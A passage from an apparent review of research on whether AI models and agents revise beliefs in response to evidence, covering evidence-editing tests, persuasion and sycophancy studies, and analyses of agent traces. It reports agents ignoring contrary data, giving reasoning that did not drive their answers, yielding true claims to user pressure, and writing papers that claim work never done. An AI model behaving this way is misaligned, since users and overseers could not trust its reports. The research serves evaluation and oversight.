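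The new method worked better than putting a fact in the original model's prompt. But the beliefs it produced were weaker under pressure than those of the 25 specially trained models, and the model gave them up when a user kept objecting. Resistance to objections is different from weight in Li and colleagues' sense, because an objection may contain no new evidence. Resistance also isn't always good, because the implanted facts are false and a model that gives one up after a good objection is responding correctly.

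Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples that provide evidence for a probability, and training another to state the same probability directly. Researchers could then give both models the same contrary evidence and measure whether the first model's belief changed less. Until someone does this, a test of resistance to objections can't show whether an implanted belief responds properly to evidence.

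### Whether decisions follow the stated belief

If a revised belief has spread to a model's decisions, those decisions should fit its new stated probability. Pal and colleagues tested this directly by offering models bets, but their test assumed that a model's goal is to win. Yamin and colleagues avoided assuming a goal by checking whether a patient's actual condition helps predict the model's decision once the model's stated probability is known.

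Researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision was still related to the actual condition after the researchers accounted for the stated probability. Knowing the actual condition reduced the error in predicting decisions by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever, but by less than 1% in several other cases.

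Random variation could explain part of this. When the researchers asked for the same probability repeatedly, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points, so a model may have based its decision on a slightly different estimate from the one it stated.

Another test checked whether models followed the rule that a higher stated probability should never make a diagnosis less likely. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no significant violations. Llama 4 Scout violated the rule in half of the comparisons between "yes" and "no" decisions about diabetes, but had no violations on the other three tasks. Most models had more violations when one of the options was to decline to decide.

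Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by a different rule, which shouldn't affect what they believe about a patient. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation, while the other models' answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the question. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning changed all four models' answers more than repetition did, by 14 to 27 points on average.

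The researchers also tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked for the probability of a condition, then for its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient. The models usually departed further from the averaging rule behind the martingale property than a statistical model trained on the data did. Models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities weren't consistently better at following the rule.

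These tests compare beliefs and decisions at one moment, without new evidence. To study revision, a researcher could ask for both before and after a new test result. If the stated probability rose from 30% to 80% but the model still recommended the same treatment, the model might not have used the result when choosing the treatment, or the treatment might be right at both probabilities. The researcher would therefore need to choose cases where the right treatment changes between the two probabilities.

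## Whether the evidence moved the answer

A model can state a new probability and apply it consistently afterwards even if the evidence did not cause the change. It might have recalled the right answer from its training, or agreed because the user sounded sure. To test whether the evidence mattered, a researcher can change only the evidence and ask again in a new conversation.

Take again the model that gave a probability of 0.6 that the naphthalene sample was impure before it learned how the sample melts. With the same likelihoods as before, it should answer like this in each version of the conversation:

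| Change to the evidence | What the user reports | Credence in impurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | The sample melted gradually | 0.8 |
| Remove it | No result | 0.6 |
| Reverse it | The sample melted sharply | 0.3 |
| Reorder it | Gradual melting first, then an unrelated remark, or the other way round | 0.8 |
| Replace it with insistence | No result, but "it's definitely impure", three times | 0.6 |

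The last row assumes that the user has no information about the sample that the model lacks. A chemist who says she is certain may know where the sample came from, so her first statement can count as evidence, but repeating it adds no further evidence.

A researcher who records only the verdict will miss some of these differences. "Impure" is the better guess at both 0.8 and 0.6, so a model should keep that verdict when the evidence is missing and change it only when the result is reversed.

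### Editing the data behind a question

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the evidence given to AI agents that analyse biological data. Their main questions come from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells. In one, the agent must choose which of four genes identified endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The agent receives the study's data and can write and run its own code. The data support the correct answer, PECAM1.

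The researchers made three further versions of the data for each question:

- A neutral version, in which they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the samples. The answer should stay the same.
- A withdrawn version without the evidence for the correct answer. In the tendon question, they deleted PECAM1 from the file.
- A reversed version in which the data support a different option. Here they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another of the four genes, PAX7.

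The researchers chose a statistic for each question before running the agents, to show which answer the data supported, and recalculated it for every edited file. They also removed traces of the editing, because an agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Only 22 of the 193 questions could be settled by a single statistic, and for four of those the original data didn't support the official answer, which left 18 questions.

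The agents were Claude Code with three Claude models, Codex with two GPT-5.6 models, and Biomni, a biomedical agent, with Claude Sonnet 5. They had no access to the web. These are their results as percentages, where "credit" is the score for giving the original answer:

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Said the withdrawn data could not decide | Followed reversed data | Credit after reversal |
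|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 31 | 72 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 37 | 63 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5 in Biomni | 100 | – | 72 | 28 | 67 | 28 |

On average, the three Claude Code agents still earned 77% of the credit after the researchers had withdrawn the evidence. The same agents answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data at all. An agent that loses its evidence should fall back on what it knew before, and these agents already knew enough to answer most of the questions. The 77% therefore shows that the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent used the data, which is Zhang and Li's main point, but it doesn't show that the agents reasoned badly.

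When evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents reported that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of runs. Even when they did report this, they gave the original answer 84% of the time. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". In the tendon question, for example, Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the file and then chose it as "the only option left".

That answer is easy to defend because the agent could use general knowledge to rule out the other three genes, which are well-known markers of other cell types, and the question didn't allow it to decline. When the researchers added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data, and their credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Even without this option, withdrawing the evidence had lowered their average stated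 confidence from 90 to 69 out of 100. So the missing evidence had lowered their confidence in many runs where it left the answer unchanged.

### When data contradict what a model knows

Reversing the evidence is a harder test, because relying on earlier knowledge no longer explains why an agent would ignore the data. The Claude Code agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

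Keeping an answer despite contrary data can still be reasonable. One question concerned RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the rod cells of the eye. In the reversed data, RHO was far more active in the cone cells. Sonnet 5 decided that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from what it knew of biology. It was right about the biology and right to suspect the column, which the researchers had altered. The model again had to choose between a claim and an auxiliary assumption, in this case that the file's labels were correct, and the claim had far more evidence behind it.

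Zhang and Li accept that distrusting a surprising measurement can be good practice, but they object that the agents distrusted only evidence that contradicted the expected answer. This objection is weak by itself, since surprising results deserve more checking than expected ones. Their other findings are harder to explain as reasonable caution. In most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. They followed reversals only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when the new data looked biologically ordinary, such as a different mix of cell types.

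In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the gene names in ten questions with code numbers. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when they could see the names. So the agents were able to analyse the data, but when they saw the names, what they already knew often overrode the result. Some of those refusals to follow the data may have been justified, because an agent can only notice that values are implausible for a gene if it knows which gene it is looking at.

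One result fits this explanation less well. In the main experiment, the agents followed reversals in 62% of the runs where they had answered correctly without data and in 57% of the other runs. If earlier knowledge were the whole problem, they should have followed fewer reversals on the questions they could already answer.

Zhang and Li combine the tests into a single score. An answer counts only if it is correct on the original data, the agent changes it or reports a problem after withdrawal, and the agent follows the reversal. The Claude Code agents scored 41%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 95%. The measure is strict, since it fails an agent that correctly suspects tampering. It can also reward the wrong behavior. Haiku, the least accurate model, scored highest at 56%, partly because it changed its answer after withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing.

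The neutral edits are the closest this study comes to a reordering test. The agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases, as often as when they repeated a run on identical data. But the agents use code to calculate averages, and an average doesn't depend on the order of the rows. Order mattered in earlier studies in which models read the evidence themselves. Igoe and colleagues found that early results counted for more, while Kawada and Kellis found that later messages did.

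When a second model judges revisions, its accuracy also matters. Zhang and Li asked Claude Opus 5.5 to grade runs, giving it the official answer and a shortened record of each. When one run had followed the reversed data and another had not, the judge preferred the first only about 12% of the time. This rose to more than 80% after the researchers told the judge that agreeing with the official answer was not enough.

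A grader can miss a good response to evidence even without such a bias. On an artificial genetics problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups. The estimate changed with the evidence exactly as it should have, but both answers scored zero because the correct values were 2.40 and −2.40.

### Insistence in place of evidence

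Developers have reason to worry about insistence from users in particular. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, often increases after training on human preferences, even though that training is meant to improve the model's behavior.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct answers to 1,236 yes-or-no questions. Some tested general knowledge, some came from medical research, and some asked whether a statement was hateful. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer by repetition, by logic, by claiming credibility or by appealing to emotion. After each of up to four messages, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt, read the answer from the token probabilities, and left this exchange out of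 the conversation. They checked the answer separately because a model's answer can shift even when its reply rejects the argument.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the messages failed to turn a right answer into a wrong one:

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
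| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Llama 3.2-3B usually changed its answer after the first message. Larger models did not always resist more. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted less than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three sets. None of the six models was a leading model when the study appeared, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

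Some of these messages also included a logical argument or a claim about a source, which would be evidence if it were true, and a model can't always tell that it is false. Only the repeated assertions contain almost no information, and the table averages them with the other three kinds of appeal. Some answers may also have been easy to overturn. Huang and colleagues kept questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, but a much smaller model could have been nearly undecided about the same questions.

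They also repeated the test while asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Reflecting on an opinion can strengthen it in people, but the models' resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, although it mostly rose for Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral. A researcher who asks for a credence after every message may therefore change the revision she is trying to measure.

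Huang and colleagues made some models much harder to persuade. On questions chosen because models had given way on them, GPT-4o-mini kept 60.1% of its answers with ordinary instructions, 95.0% when told to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, and 98.6% after training on such cases. But all the messages argued for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its mind would score 100%. The improvement could therefore come from better judgment or from stubbornness.

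To separate the effects of pressure and evidence, a test has to vary them independently. Atri proposes this kind of test in *The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization*, with a "pressure ladder" and an "evidence toggle", and reports a pilot to show that it is feasible. The simplest version could compare four conversations about the naphthalene, with or without a new melting result, and with an insistent or neutral user. A model guided by evidence should revise its answer when it gets the result, and by the same amount whether or not the user insists. A stubborn model keeps its answer in all four conversations, and a sycophantic one changes its answer whenever the user insists.

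### Agreeing for the sake of argument

Some apparent changes of belief are only agreements about how to talk. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressured models to abandon five claims that hardly anyone doubts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Moon landings happened. They appealed to friendship, argued that a model can't really know anything it learned from text, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or challenged its way of arguing, but they presented no evidence about the claims themselves. They chose each step based on the model's last reply and stopped when it endorsed a false alternative or openly suspended judgment.

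In October 2025, several models gave in to researchers' arguments. For example, Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers argued that friends must trust each other. The examples show that such conversations can happen, but Sokol and colleagues say they don't show how often a given strategy works.

Some models in a second group, from February 2026, held out much longer. According to the supplement by Sokol and colleagues, GPT-5.2 didn't give way once in 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave way on all five claims. GPT-5.2 offered to reason from "the Earth is flat" as a premise but refused to state it as fact. Claude Opus 4.6 described the manipulation step by step and declined to take part.

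Accepting a premise for the sake of argument is not a revision, but it can look like one. Someone who searched the conversation for "the Earth is flat" would count this as a revision, and so might someone who asked a follow-up question within the premise. Even a separate yes-or-no prompt won't help if the model answers as though the premise still applies. A researcher can ask the model to set the premise aside, or ask a question with practical consequences, such as the shortest flight route from Santiago to Sydney.

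Some models change their answer and then change it back. Gemini 3 Pro affirmed that evolution is false, then withdrew that statement when the researchers demanded that it drop every qualification. It described its earlier agreement as an attempt to fit in with the user's framework. A test that ended when the model first agreed would have missed the withdrawal.

In a final experiment, Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality in its opening instructions. After long pressure about the Moon landings, it said it had no justified credence in them, but would say 50% if it had to give a number. They infer that its usual resistance reflects how its developers trained it to argue rather than a stable view of the world. This is a lot to conclude from one model and one topic, and in the main paper they claim only that the claims they tested were not protected in every conversation.

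The model said it gave 50% because it couldn't verify the reliability of its training without relying on that same training. This argument applies equally to everything else it learned in the same way, including the melting point of naphthalene and the capital of France. If the model still gave those claims 99%, it had accepted the argument only where the user was pressing it.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

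The friendly version of GPT-5.2 gave a philosophical argument as its reason for withdrawing its claim about the Moon. But the ordinary version kept the claim when faced with the same kind of argument, so the argument wasn't enough by itself to produce the change. The difference between the versions was the instruction to be friendly, which the model didn't mention. The argument may still have been necessary, since the friendly version also kept the claim for a while, and one conversation could have gone differently by chance.

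Zhang and Li cite studies from 2023 and 2025 showing that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer. They test this by editing the data. If an agent says it chose an answer because of a result, the researcher can reverse the result and see whether the answer changes. Opus 5.5's written analysis of the original data on the tendon question looked careful. Yet it chose PECAM1 in all three runs with the gene deleted and in all three with the values swapped, so its answer did not depend on the analysis it had described.

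The description could still be true. The data and the model's memory both supported PECAM1, and either was enough to produce that answer, so removing one would not change it. The reversed data are more informative because they conflict with the model's memory. With those data, Opus always answered this question from memory.

The agents often acknowledged this. On another question, Opus wrote that it had reached its answer by ruling out the other options, "not because the data show it". Claude agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs where they followed reversed data, but in only 13% of runs where they kept the original answer. Their reports therefore distinguished the two cases quite well. But an agent can tell whether its answer agrees with the data by comparing them, without knowing what caused the answer, so good reports of this kind are weak evidence that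 a model can identify its own reasons.

### Reading the traces of research agents

Researchers can read what an agent wrote during a task, even when it is too late to edit the evidence it saw. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mostly required following a procedure. Others required finding something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected.

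From these runs they took a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by its role in the reasoning. Suppose an agent proposes that a solution contains silver, which forms a white solid with chloride. The labels would go roughly like this:

| What the agent writes or sees | Label |
|---|---|
| "The solution may contain silver." | Hypothesis |
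| "If so, adding chloride should produce a white solid." | Test |
| No solid forms. | Evidence |
| "This counts against silver." | Judgment |
| "So it probably isn't silver." | Update |
| "The ion is copper." | Commitment |

The labelling model then linked the steps, for example to show which evidence contradicted which hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues defined good and bad patterns of links and counted the traces that contained them. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. The agent revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

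The researchers also tried to improve the agents by starting them off with steps from earlier successful runs. In the procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks such as identifying ions, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, so the early steps and the evidence in them did not help the agents work out the rest.

The labels could be unreliable, especially since Claude Sonnet 4.5 both produced them and was one of the models tested. The researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 25 traces and found 95.7% agreement, slightly higher than the 92.6% between the experts. This is reassuring, though 25 traces is a small sample for so many different tasks.

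A larger problem is that the labels apply only to written steps. If an agent saw no white solid and silently went on to test for copper, its trace would show no update, even though the result had changed what it did next. The researchers used only traces from agents that write out their reasoning, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A missing update also isn't always a mistake. An agent whose first hypothesis passes every test has no reason to revise it, and in a procedural task there may be no hypothesis to revise. Ignored results were in fact most common in procedural tasks (82% of traces) and least common in tasks where the agent had to discover something (60%).

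The 26% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all the traces, including those in which nothing was refuted. If evidence contradicted a hypothesis in half of the traces, the agents would have revised their beliefs in about half of those. It is more serious that the agents ignored results in 60% of the discovery tasks, because those tasks can't be done well without using the results. But a long trace may count toward that 60% even if it ignored only one result.

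OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Ríos-García and colleagues found similar patterns in all three models, although the stronger ones proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence. This suggests that the patterns might persist in newer models, but three models are too few to establish this.

### Making agents record their updates

If the problem is that agents don't record their updates, one remedy is to require them to. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a way to do this, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent using it must enter every hypothesis, with a probability and a reason for it, in a registry whose entries no one can delete or overwrite. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and it must certify that any calculation it relies on is trustworthy.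 It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less.

The protocol was tested on questions about which crystal structure a particular computer simulation favours for each compound in a family, and why. The answers depend on the simulation, so the agent couldn't recall them. In one run, GPT-5.5 gave a textbook explanation of how atoms arrange themselves in a crystal a probability of 0.5, then lowered the probability to 0.14 after testing the explanation. It gave a revised version of the explanation a probability of 0.58, then lowered that to 0.18.

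Without the protocol, an agent using the same model made no belief updates and spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests. With it, the agent usually followed a piece of evidence with an update. The comparison covers only three runs of each kind, and it partly measures the effect of having a registry. The agent without the protocol had no registry for recording probabilities, so the researchers had to look for updates in its text. It may have chosen later tests in response to earlier results without stating a belief in writing.

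The registry shows that the agent lowered a probability after seeing a result, but not that the result caused the change or that the lower probability affected anything the agent did later. The agent chooses the new probability itself, with no formula connecting it to the evidence, and also decides whether the evidence is good enough to count.

Some of the recorded numbers cast doubt on whether the evidence moved the answer. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations: the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. The first is hard to reconcile with accurate probabilities, because about one in five hypotheses at 0.8 should then turn out to be false, and the chance that ten independent ones were all true would be only 11%. Hypotheses that the agent formed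 by merging others started at 0.81 on average, already high enough for the verdict "supported".

Other entries may be inconsistent with each other. One hypothesis was that differences in size and bonding between two metals can order a crystal even when their charges are the same. After two tests, the agent raised its probability for this hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83. The hypothesis became part of the run's final rule, which ended at 0.96. If the rule implies the hypothesis, the rule can't be more probable than the hypothesis. The agent might have found more support for the hypothesis without updating its entry, in which case the registry no longer showed what the agent believed.

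The causal test can also be applied to the registry. A researcher could copy the agent and its registry partway through a run, give one copy the real result and the other the opposite result, and see whether the recorded probabilities diverge. She could also change a recorded probability in a copy, say from 0.16 to 0.9. An agent that uses its registry should either build on the hypothesis or notice that the attached evidence doesn't support such a high probability. If it does neither, it is writing to the registry without using it.

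Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a program or a second agent check the evidence, and *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to do so. In that study, nine agents wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems, together with their code and logs. An AI judge found that 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because the agent reported work it had never done or numbers that contradicted its logs. The check was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent that passed most often. But the judge could at least compare the agents' claims with a log of what they had run. There is no such log for a probability in the registry, because the only record of what the agent believed is the one it wrote itself.
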